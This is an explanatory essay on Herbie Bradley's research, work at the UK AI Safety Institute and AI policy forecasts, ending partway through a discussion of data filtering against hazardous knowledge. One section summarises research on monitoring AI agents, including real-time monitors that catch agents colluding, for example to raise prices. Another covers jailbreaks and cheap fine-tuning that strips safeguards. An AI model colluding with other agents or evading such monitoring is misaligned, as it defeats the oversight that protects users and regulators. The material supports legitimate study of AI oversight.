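# Herbie Bradley at the UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute, and Bradley's writing on AI policy

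## Who is Herbie Bradley, and what did Bradley do in the British government?

Herbie Bradley is a machine learning researcher and writer on AI policy who was a staff member of the British government's frontier AI team from summer 2023 until October 2024. Ministers set up the team in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce to study the most advanced AI systems. It became the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) that November and the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Before joining, Bradley built and studied language models at the University of Cambridge and at EleutherAI, an open research collective. Since leaving, Bradley has written about where AI is heading and what governments should do about it.

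Much of this work involves a few technical ideas. A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the predictions are good. Training takes computing power, or compute, and only a few companies can pay for enough of it to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, costs far less, so it matters a good deal who holds the weights. Some companies keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send in questions. The developer of an open-weight model puts them online, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately or fine-tune it for purposes the developer did not have in mind. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model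 can do or how safely it behaves, and testers run a pre-deployment evaluation before the model's release.

### Research before the government job

On a personal website, Bradley describes a doctorate in Cambridge's Department of Engineering on how to make synthetic data better and more varied. Synthetic data is training material written by a model instead of a person. Bradley's earlier projects applied AI to climate science and to imitating physical simulations.

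Throughout 2022 and 2023 Bradley was also a researcher at EleutherAI, a collective that grew out of an online chat group. Its members, many of them volunteers, train language models and publish the models, data and code so that people outside the large companies can study them. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released sixteen models for this purpose, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They trained one model of each size on a public collection of English text and another on a copy with near-duplicates removed. The eight models trained on each version were given the same text in the same order, and the team saved 154 snapshots of each model during training. Researchers can therefore study when in training a model developed a behavior, and can rerun the last part of training with altered text to see whether the behavior changes.

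Bradley was one of thirteen authors and, according to the paper's list of contributions, carried out one analysis in a case study of gender bias and wrote parts of that study. The team retrained models over the final 7% or 21% of their training with most pronouns switched to feminine ones, then checked whether the models still associated occupations with genders. Bradley's analysis used a test called WinoBias. In one sample item, a mover greets a librarian and asks where the books are, and the model must choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, and 0.5 means it followed the stereotype no more often than chance.

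The retraining lowered measured bias and did little harm to the models' general language ability. However, if the items divide evenly between the two pronouns, a model that always answers "her" will also score 0.5, and retraining on feminine pronouns might well push a model toward that answer. Most of the difficulty in evaluation is working out what a test score means, and the British government would soon need people who could do this for much larger systems.

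Bradley had a bigger role at CarperAI, an offshoot of EleutherAI, supervising the volunteers who designed OpenELM, a software library. The library combines language models with evolutionary search, in which a program changes existing candidates, scores the results and keeps the best. Researchers had long tried to evolve computer code but had struggled with ordinary programming languages, where a random change usually breaks a working program. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman and colleagues proposed having a language model make the changes, since a model trained on human code tends to suggest edits that a programmer might make. OpenELM made this approach available as free software. It also lets a language model score the results, as the survey *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (2024) notes.

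The clearest picture of how this works comes from *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), a paper with Bradley as a corresponding author and OpenELM underneath it. One of its tasks is to produce stories about a spy and a politician. The program lays out a grid that runs from horror to romance along one side and from tragic to happy endings along the other, and then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a story from the grid at random.
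2. It shows that story to a language model as part of a prompt and gets a new one back.
3. It asks a model whether the new story is good and on topic, and where it belongs on each side of the grid.
4. It places the new story in the matching cell if the cell is empty or holds a worse one.

Unlike a search for quality alone, this search has a reason to visit the dull or difficult cells, because even a mediocre tragic romance counts as progress if the search hasn't produced one yet. The researchers ran 2,000 rounds and repeated the whole exercise five times, and their method filled more of the grid with good text than the alternatives did. That finding alone would be weak evidence, because a model's ratings both guided the search and scored the results. The researchers also had people rate a selection of the texts, and the human ratings agreed reasonably well with the model's. The paper suggests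 using such a search to write varied data for fine-tuning, which links it directly to the doctorate.

By then Bradley had also begun to write on policy. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a national data trust, a public body that would scrape the internet, license the results to commercial AI developers and take a percentage of their revenue to support artists and others whose work the models depend on. The trust's bargaining power would depend on developers' need for human writing, and they listed synthetic data, Bradley's doctoral subject, among the things that could undermine that power. Another 2023 paper dealt with the fine-tuning of models that anyone can download.

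### From taskforce to institute

The government that hired Bradley, like others, had no settled channel to the private companies building the leading AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. States built the nuclear weapons of the last century themselves, as Time observed, so officials could follow that work from the inside. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the main AI companies, thought he could connect government with these companies, and he helped design the taskforce in spring 2023.

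The taskforce started with £100 million. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that has compared the world's AI safety institutes, dates it to April and June 2023 and places its successor in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as a "startup within government". The work was to include evaluating AI systems before and after release, basic research on AI safety, and international meetings. The think tank lists $10 million in 2024/25 for US AISI, the American counterpart in the Commerce Department. The two sums cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to what each body could spend in a year.

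In November 2023 the government hosted other countries and AI companies at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became UK AISI. The taskforce was already several months old, and Bradley had joined it that summer. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes the institute as born out of the summit, which is right about the institute under its new name.

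The institute then sought senior researchers. Granados Hernández writes that it recruited from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and other leading laboratories, and that this helped the companies trust it. One example is Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job at the institute. In December 2023 he agreed to join, and he started in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, which the institute published in October 2024, Irving wrote that he joined partly because coordination over AI is important and short of resources.

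Irving's later essay, *Reflections on AISI*, gives some of the few concrete details of daily work at the institute in Bradley's time. Within days of Irving's arrival, colleagues wanted his help with the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies, to get the technical details right. Shortly afterwards the institute formed a team to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Irving had expected to give up research for policy advice. He found far more room for research than he had thought possible outside a company, and he now calls his earlier view "a bad take".

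By May 2024 the institute had 30 staff, according to BusinessCloud, and was about to open an office in San Francisco. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said the office would let it draw on Silicon Valley's talent. According to its fourth progress report, dated 20 May 2024, the institute had since February published its first technical blog post and the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. It had also open-sourced Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so that other testers could use the same tools and check one another's methods.

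A blog post, a report and a piece of software are a respectable output for thirty people in about three months, though an outsider can learn little from them about how good the testing was. In September the institute called for submissions to a conference where AI companies and researchers would work on safety frameworks, the companies' written rules for handling dangerous capabilities. On 15 October it offered outside researchers grants of up to £200,000, and Bradley left that month.

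### Bradley's own part

Bradley describes the job in one sentence, as helping to build up the team, give policy advice, prepare the Bletchley summit, and research how to evaluate frontier models. Granados Hernández writes that Bradley helped to set up the institute, and the announcement of The Entrepreneurs Network's interview *The Codemakers* calls Bradley a former "member of the technical staff". Both descriptions fit Bradley's account but add little detail, and both may well rest on what Bradley told the writers.

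These accounts give a clear outline of Bradley's job but few details of the work. Bradley does not name any model tested or report written in the role. Inspect, the scientific report and the San Francisco office were achievements of the institute, and the accounts do not credit Bradley in particular with any of them. Some of the institute's best-known results came after Bradley left. Its testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 before that model's release in 2025, and they published their evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026.

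Of the four tasks, the research on evaluations drew most obviously on Bradley's earlier career. Bradley had scored language models for bias and built software in which one model grades another, and so knew how such tests work and how they mislead. Bradley does not say how much of the roughly fifteen months went to this research and how much to hiring and the summit.

### *Visibility into AI Agents*

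Bradley kept publishing as an academic while in government. In January 2024, Bradley and eleven co-authors released *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024), a paper on how to keep track of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal, such as planning and booking a holiday, through many actions with little human direction. The paper lists Bradley's affiliation as the University of Cambridge and should not be taken as the institute's policy.

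The paper is relevant to the institute's work because it starts from a limit of pre-deployment evaluation. Testers examine a model as the developer hands it over, but users then fine-tune it, connect it to outside tools, or wrap it in software that feeds its own plans back to it. Each of these changes can make the model more capable or more dangerous than the version tested. The paper concludes that somebody also has to know who uses agents, where, and for what, and it examines three ways of finding out.

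An agent identifier is a label on an agent's actions, like the header that a web browser sends with each request. If people complain to a regulator about a financial scam and the suspect transactions carry identifiers, the regulator can match an identifier to a record of the agent, its developer and its user. It can then ask the company that runs the agent to investigate or shut the agent down.

In real-time monitoring, software watches an agent as it acts and can step in. If an agent tries to make an unusually large payment, the company running it can pause the agent until the user confirms, much as a bank freezes a card when it suspects fraud. The software can also watch many agents together to detect possible collusion that wouldn't be visible from one agent alone, such as a large number of agents raising prices in step.

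Activity logs are records of an agent's inputs and outputs, and they are useful for investigating harms that build up slowly. "Visibility into AI Agents" gives the hypothetical example of an agent that screens and interviews job applicants, decides whom to hire and then tracks their performance. A bias in its choices might show only after years and across many companies, and an investigator would need old records to find it.

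These measures affect privacy differently. Monitoring can work without storing anything. A messaging service's filter can delete abusive messages without keeping a transcript, and some cloud companies already sell language models to businesses on roughly those terms. But a monitor catches only what it can recognize immediately, so detecting slower harms requires logs, the most intrusive of the three measures. Chan and colleagues warn that if people hand more of their affairs to agents, a record of the agent becomes a record of the person. Such records are also easier to collect because so much of the activity passes through a few companies, and a government or a company could abuse them. They propose limiting collection according to the risk of the activity and giving most investigators only summaries or records without names. Anyone who wanted to identify a user would have to show a compelling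 need, get approval from an independent third party, or both. Data trusts are again one possible keeper of the records.

The scheme is weakest where a user downloads an open-weight model and runs an agent privately, since no company is then involved that could attach a label or keep a log. The paper discusses two substitutes. Cloud companies that rent out compute could ask large customers for proof that they use such measures, and banks or websites could refuse agents that carry no identifier. Both have drawbacks. A handful of firms dominate the supply of compute, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society, and a rule against unlabelled agents could push people towards a few approved suppliers.

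Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards, supported by free certification of the kind that spread encryption across the web. They concede that voluntary standards might not expose malicious use, which is a large concession because malicious use is the first reason they list for wanting visibility. They call for more research rather than immediate adoption, which seems to be as strong a conclusion as their case supports.

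### The lesson about state capacity, and work since 2025

In the interview for *The Codemakers*, Anastasia Bektimirova of The Entrepreneurs Network asked Bradley what the institute can teach about state capacity (a government's ability to get things done) and how Britain might build an advantage in AI. In the 2026 article for CEPA, Bradley attributed the institute's success to "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent".

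This insider's list is plausible, and the events of 2023 and 2024 support most of it. The money came at the start, and the San Francisco office was partly meant to help with recruiting. Irving puts more weight on the order in which things happened. He says that officials who get unusual freedom and produce results with it are given more, and that the friction of working inside government eased over his two years. If he is right, the institute partly earned its "freedom to operate", and another government could not expect the same outcome just by granting that freedom on the first day.

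Bradley's list also leaves out the companies. The institute cannot impose decisions on them, and it has tested their models before release because they agreed to share them. Hiring from the laboratories gave the institute expertise and, if Granados Hernández is right about trust, much of that cooperation too. A government without a leading AI laboratory in its capital would struggle to copy this, however much will and money it had.

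Since leaving, Bradley has advised governments, think tanks and startups on the direction and effects of AI, and helped organize a workshop on synthetic data at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. Bradley also wrote *The Great Refactor*, a software security proposal for the American think tank Institute for Progress. Most of Bradley's public writing appears on the blog AI Pathways. In *About AI Pathways*, Bradley (2025) writes that public awareness of where AI is going lags well behind what insiders privately agree on, and that the blog is meant to narrow the gap. In 2026, Granados Hernández described Bradley as a Cambridge PhD candidate who was founding an AI startup in San Francisco.

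## What did Bradley expect of AI safety institutes and American AI policy?

Donald Trump won the American presidential election a month after Bradley left the British government. In January 2025 Bradley opened the blog AI Pathways with an essay on the consequences, *AI Strategy for a New American President* (2025). Bradley had spent the two months since the election talking to AI researchers and policy people in Washington, San Francisco, New York, London and Brussels, and concluded that almost everyone outside Washington was underrating the change. President Biden's administration had relied heavily on pre-deployment evaluations and risk assessment to govern frontier models. Bradley had just helped the British government build up the same approach, but thought it was coming to an end.

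### How other governments got access to American models

Bradley's argument about safety institutes starts from the fact that all the leading AI companies are American, with the arguable exception of DeepSeek in China. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google.) An American company has strong reasons to work with the US government on safety testing and much weaker reasons to work with anyone else. This is especially true of testing for national security risks, such as whether a model could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. Other governments can appeal only to the company's wish to do business in their countries. The European Union's supporters have long hoped that its rules would spread abroad this way, but Bradley thinks they greatly exaggerate the effect.

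British testers had nevertheless examined American models, which Bradley attributed to US AISI. This was a small team inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. The Biden administration had made the team the government's central point of contact with AI companies, and the White House encouraged other interested agencies to work through it. US AISI then brought in foreign partners. Under a memorandum of understanding, US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They later tested Meta's Llama 3 405B with Singapore's institute, as a demonstration for a larger group. That last test is weak evidence about access, since Llama is open-weight and any government could have downloaded it.

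US AISI chaired the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which held an event in San Francisco in November 2024. The Network's members cooperate through memoranda and other non-binding agreements. Bradley thought the Network extended companies' incentive to cooperate with the US government to other countries, because a company that worked with US AISI would end up working with US AISI's partners too.

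But the arrangement could cover only tests that US AISI took part in. If the new president took away US AISI's central role, other federal agencies would do more of the testing, outside the Network, and foreign institutes would see fewer models. Bradley therefore expected less international testing, but was unsure whether this would be bad. The Network kept control over frontier AI from being concentrated in one place, but each extra government added a security risk and perhaps another definition of safety.

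Bradley had little faith in most of the smaller institutes. Almost none had built a sizeable team of technical testers or shown any sign of wanting to. Singapore's institute concentrated on encouraging academic research and building tools. The institutes in Canada, Australia, France and Japan seemed to Bradley to be gestures towards the importance of AI, and Bradley asked whether Kenya needed one. The EU AI Office was an awkward member because it enforces the EU's AI law, so its membership tied NIST, which had joined for informal cooperation, to a foreign regulator.

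Bradley rated the AI safety summits more highly, while admitting some bias after helping with the first one at Bletchley. There, leading companies and many countries promised to cooperate on testing. The promises made it politically harder for a company to refuse a test, because officials could remind it of what it had signed. But they did not give companies any new way to release a model safely, and they were not binding, so a company with enough at stake could still refuse and accept the embarrassment.

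### The forecasts

Bradley did not expect Trump to close US AISI. It had only a handful of technical staff, but they were well regarded and other agencies could use them. Bradley advised it to focus on national security and thought it might move to the Energy Department, which had a far larger budget, computing expertise at its national laboratories, and its own tests under way with several AI companies. Bradley also expected hiring to get harder. The team had already lost at least one recruit from industry because of a strict conflict-of-interest policy.

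The main forecasts appear below with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Forecast, January 2025 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Testing moves towards national security agencies, and US AISI may move to the Energy Department | Trump gave the National Security Agency the deciding role in June 2026; the renamed US AISI was still in the Commerce Department that May | Right about the agencies, wrong so far about Energy |
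| Chip export controls stay and tighten | Looser in 2025, partly tighter in 2026 | Failed in 2025, did better in 2026 |
| Export controls on some models' weights may come | In June 2026 officials restricted foreigners' use of one model | Close, but a different measure |
| AI companies and the security services draw closer | Pentagon deals with Google, OpenAI and xAI; a public break with Anthropic | Broadly right, but loosely worded |
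| A federal law may override state AI laws | An executive order in December 2025, but no such law | Too hedged to score |
| Pre-deployment evaluations lose influence | Out of favour in 2025, back in 2026 | Held at first, then failed |

The last row comes from Bradley's New Year's list of what would be "in" and "out" as useful work for AI policy. AI security, reliable AI for defence, and forecasts of the economic effects of AI agents were in. The longer "out" list had tests for bias, pre-deployment safety evaluations by third parties, safety cases, work on robustness and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), frameworks for assessing risk, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what the parts of a model do internally). Bradley had earlier run a bias test for the Pythia paper, and UK AISI had formed its safety case team while Bradley worked there.

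It is hard to say what would count as success or failure for several items on the list, because Bradley named no measure of influence and no date. The items on evaluations and jailbreaking are easier to judge, since both became matters of presidential policy.

### Government testing goes out and comes back

The forecast about evaluations seemed accurate for a year. US AISI's first director left shortly after the inauguration, and in June 2025 the administration renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The administration's officials presented themselves as opponents of Biden's approach (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

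In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington because it could find and exploit security flaws in software, and they worried about who else might use it. The White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The White House had no specific legal power to block the model. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its already bad relationship with the administration.

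In early May, CAISI announced agreements to evaluate some models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, so the testing that Bradley had put on the "out" list had continued under the new name. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said future models should go through a process before release "just like an FDA drug", which was very different from the policy Bradley had expected.

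Trump signed an executive order on the subject on 2 June 2026, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical one in late May, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The scheme works in three steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
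2. The director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to their first trusted partners.

The order, issued seventeen months after Bradley's essay, made the scheme voluntary. It also bears out Bradley's forecast that testing would move towards national security agencies. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stressed that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires the lead agencies to consult several offices, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

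Bradley listed the examination of models by an outside body before release as "out", with no exception for national security, but CAISI's agreements still provide for it. In the list's defense, the testing that came back was a classified test of cyber capabilities, which is closer in purpose to the "AI security" on the "in" list than to Biden's safety evaluations.

The new system is also much harder to check from outside. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). The White House said on 3 August that it had finalized the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News,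 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

CAISI survived, as Bradley had predicted, and was not absorbed into this system. Bradley was also right about hiring. In April 2026 officials dismissed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, and this was the closest CAISI had come to the department where Bradley had suggested placing it. By October CAISI seems to have changed its name again. The British institute refers to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in *Towards technical best practice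 for frontier AI development* (2026), and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses the matching initials.

### Chips, models and foreigners

Bradley expected Trump to keep and tighten the controls on selling advanced chips to China, because Bradley thought rivalry with China would drive much of the new AI policy. In 2025, the Commerce Department blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with Biden's limits, but allowed them again after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. Huang also appealed to the rivalry, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American designs. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes a split behind this decision between national security experts, who wanted to deny China the chips, and technology executives, who wanted the sales.

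Bradley remarked in passing that the controls would work only if the several agencies responsible for them could coordinate and run them efficiently. That remark has held up better than the forecast itself. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who had worked on Biden's controls, described what went wrong in an interview with Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*. American rules had banned sales of these chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. Near the end of Biden's term, officials introduced a licence requirement for chip sales to every country, and deleted the older passage on Chinese companies abroad because the new rule already covered them. Trump's officials then said they would not enforce the new rule and would replace it. More than a year later they had not replaced it, and some companies concluded that they did not need a licence to sell to a Chinese firm's subsidiary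 in, for example, Malaysia.

The Commerce Department closed this gap around the end of May 2026, with emergency guidance issued on a Sunday. Nobody outside the trade knows how many chips went through it, because companies that need no licence do not have to report their sales. McGuire has an interest in defending Biden's rules, but the emergency guidance suggests the gap was serious. McGuire said a second gap was still open in mid-June. A go-between in Malaysia, for example, could have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make advanced chips for a Chinese company, because officials were not enforcing a separate rule that required checks on such orders. Bradley's forecast was therefore wrong for 2025 and partly right for 2026.

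Bradley also thought that the government might put export controls on weights, to stop companies from running some models outside American data centres. The Biden administration had introduced controls on exporting models, but the Trump administration did not enforce them. In June 2026 the government went further than Bradley had suggested. Export controls on weights would still have let people abroad use models running in American data centres, but the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that, by McGuire's account, barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic could not readily tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off Americans too. The model had been released on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday.

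The apparent cause was a jailbreak that Amazon's chief executive had raised with the administration. McGuire called the prevalence of critical jailbreaks "kind of the key question" for future regulation. Bradley had put jailbreaking on the "out" list, which was probably the list's clearest mistake.

### The companies, the states and Congress

Bradley's forecast of closer ties between AI companies and the security services was broadly correct. Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful purpose, on terms that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted, and NSA staff were testing Mythos. Bradley had named xAI as a company to watch. But Bradley had mainly expected the government to help companies protect their weights and secrets, perhaps by placing its own security experts inside them, whereas the Pentagon deals are about using the models. Bradley also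 did not foresee the break with Anthropic, whose partnership with the defence contractor Palantir was one of the essay's examples of the trend. The administration labelled Anthropic a national security threat after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

Bradley wrote only that a messy patchwork of state laws would give the federal government a reason to override them, possibly with a light-touch law, and that it was unclear how much Congress would care. Trump did pursue this with an executive order in December 2025. *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (Lathrop GPM, 2026) discusses the order. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's AI law, and White House officials worked to defeat AI bills in several Republican states. But Bradley had been writing about a federal law, and Congress had not passed one.

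One attempt at such a law was a wide-ranging AI bill that Representative Jay Obernolte was preparing in the spring of 2026. Transformer reported that Representative Sam Liccardo withdrew support for it, suggesting that its federal safety standards were too weak to justify overriding state rules. Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a separate bill that would, among other things, formally authorize CAISI. That would give government testing of models a firmer legal basis, which is hard to reconcile with the "out" list.

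Congress moved on chips in the direction Bradley had expected Trump to take. McGuire said in June that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed eighteen export control bills in a couple of months, and expected some to end up in the annual defence bill. One of the biggest, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least the next few years.

### Did UK AISI lose access?

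Bradley's argument about access implied that UK AISI would see fewer American models if US AISI lost its central role. Events have partly tested this prediction. UK AISI did well for more than a year after Trump's inauguration, testing GPT-5 before release in 2025 and evaluating Mythos and GPT-5.5 in 2026. This doesn't refute Bradley, because CAISI was still testing models too, but it suggests that the British institute could get access independently. It has a research agreement directly with Google DeepMind, and its evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Skilled testing of this kind gives companies a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on Washington, which Bradley's argument leaves out.

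On 22 September 2026, three months after Trump had given the deciding role to the NSA, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, quotes a senior official whose explanation began "they're American companies". Bradley's argument starts from the same point.

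On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, after access had been interrupted for 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called this a softer stance on international safety work. Nothing suggests that CAISI had regained its old role. Bradley was right that British access depends on American consent, but seems to have been wrong about who gives it. The White House could withdraw and restore that consent without any change at CAISI or in the Network.

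The episode also fits Bradley's view of voluntary commitments. UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and the promises made at the summits did not protect it once the White House asked for something different. The White House's request was also voluntary, but it worked because an American company has far more to lose by offending the US government than by disappointing the British one. Political pressure can therefore be much more effective for one government than for another.

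Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the British AI Security Institute should rely less on early access. They want it to help British testing firms win business and to research subjects such as how to identify and trace AI agents. The institute can do some of its testing without permission. When it compared models' hacking ability, it found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Without access to the American companies' models, it could therefore still study such capabilities, but several months later.

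This is also the best reply to Bradley's doubts about the smaller institutes. Ten other countries have set up bodies like Britain's, and few could expect the White House to change its mind for them in 17 days. But several national institutes already use UK AISI's free Inspect software, which lets even a small team examine any model it can download.

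## What did Bradley argue about open models and open-source software?

Bradley came to the British government from EleutherAI, which released its models for free, and within months had co-written a paper on the dangers of models that anyone can download. This is a smaller change than it looks, because Bradley's EleutherAI paper is mostly about how to do research, while the later one is about what other people can do with a model after its release.

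### Science in the open

*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory that did almost all its work on a public chat server. Anyone could join, read a project's plans and failed experiments, and offer to help. The paper compares this with open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on, and where strangers often find the bugs. It reports that a few newcomers with little background in computing became core contributors or project leaders within weeks.

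Bradley and the other authors spend very little of the paper arguing that openness serves safety. EleutherAI's founders set out in July 2020 to make a public equivalent of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, partly so that outsiders could study it and its dangers would not be "hidden behind closed doors". The authors state that they are discussing an open research process, not the release of finished models, and accept that sharing some information could do more harm than good. EleutherAI thought carefully before releasing a major model, but it couldn't check every conversation on its server and relied on community norms. Those norms offer little protection, since a stranger can read the server without accepting them.

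Bradley's 2023 paper cites this 2022 paper for the view that the safety of AI systems is "best served through open study of their failures". The 2022 paper makes a more modest claim. Its examples show that openness attracted helpers and sped up projects, but not that it made any model safer.

### Why cheaper fine-tuning might do harm

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, list Bradley as belonging to both UK AISI and Cambridge. A "downloadable model" is their term for an open-weight model. They define risk as a product:

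risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is how severe and how common the sources of harm are. Exposure is the extent to which people are in their way, and vulnerability is how badly people suffer when harmed. For a flood, hazard is how high and how often the river rises, exposure is how many people live beside it, and vulnerability is how poorly their houses withstand water. The paper discusses only hazard. Because risk is the product of the three factors, better defences could lower it even while the hazard grows, so the paper's conclusion is narrower than a claim that open models make the world more dangerous overall.

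Researchers kept finding ways to make fine-tuning cheaper. One method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact set of corrections to them. A full table of corrections to a 1,000-by-1,000 block of weights has a million entries. LoRA represents that table as the product of two smaller ones, say 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000, which have 8,000 entries in total. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of about 10,000, to roughly 17 million, and seemed to work as well as full fine-tuning. Combining LoRA with another technique, which stores each weight less precisely, reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold.

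The paper first argues that cheaper fine-tuning could increase hazard by making misuse more worthwhile. Suppose that people misuse a model when they expect the benefit to outweigh the expense, effort and risk. The benefit depends on their motives, which cheap fine-tuning does not change. But cheap fine-tuning makes misuse easier if a fine-tuned model can coach somebody who lacks expertise, and riskier if it also helps governments to catch or deter offenders. Chan and colleagues think it helps governments little. A state trying to trace an attack usually lacks evidence from the right place, or authority across a border, and cheaper fine-tuning supplies neither. States can also already afford to build the models they need. On balance, the barriers to misuse therefore fall, and some people for whom it was not quite worthwhile will find that it now is.

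The second route is cost sharing. Volunteers could pool their computers to train one model, or fine-tune separate models for separate skills and then combine them. In one experiment that the paper cites, training over a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. If many groups can build capable models this way, evaluators will have to test far more models for dangerous abilities. Proper evaluations are slow and expensive, and some of the developers may be anonymous. Bradley and his co-authors say the hazard would not rise if testers could reliably check every model before release, but they did not think testers could. Bradley was helping to build a government testing team at the time.

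The paper argues that the question of open weights still matters, even though falling costs may eventually let people train a capable model from scratch. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, as reported, and the cost halves every nine months, a rate other researchers had found in computer vision, it would take between 16 and 17 halvings, or about 12 years, to fall to $1,000. A society could do a lot in that time to strengthen its defences.

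The paper also grants that accessible fine-tuning has benefits. It lets poorly funded academics study how models fail, and it lets speakers of minority languages adapt models that no company would adapt for them. If only large companies and states could shape the best models, they could use them to influence what the public believes. Civil society groups with their own models could check facts and argue back.

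The authors propose research on defences rather than a ban on releases. Developers might train a model so that fine-tuning it for a harmful task is as hard as training a new model from scratch, or remove harmful information, including from the training data.

### How strong is the argument?

Chan and colleagues support the claim about the net effect on attackers only with reasoning. They do not estimate how many people are close to finding misuse worthwhile, how much a model's guidance would help them, or how far the cost would fall. They acknowledge that suitable training data may be hard to find and that some practical knowledge isn't written down. They also say the hazards had not yet materialized.

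The treatment of defenders seems to be the weakest step, because the detailed argument covers only states. Companies and volunteers do much of the defending in computer security, and many of them are short of money, so cheaper tools could help them a great deal. The paper mentions that cheap fine-tuning might improve automated searches for software flaws, and that harm could then fall even if attacks became more frequent. The net effect in that field could be helpful or harmful. The argument about oversight is stronger, since it depends only on the premise that good evaluations cost more than small developers will pay.

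### A test of one defence

In August 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and UK AISI, including Irving but not Bradley, gave the suggestion about training data a substantial test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model trained without text on a dangerous subject would still lack knowledge of it after release. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words), using the same architecture as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Some models were trained on the full data and others on filtered versions.

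The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. They noticed that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never saw the options together.

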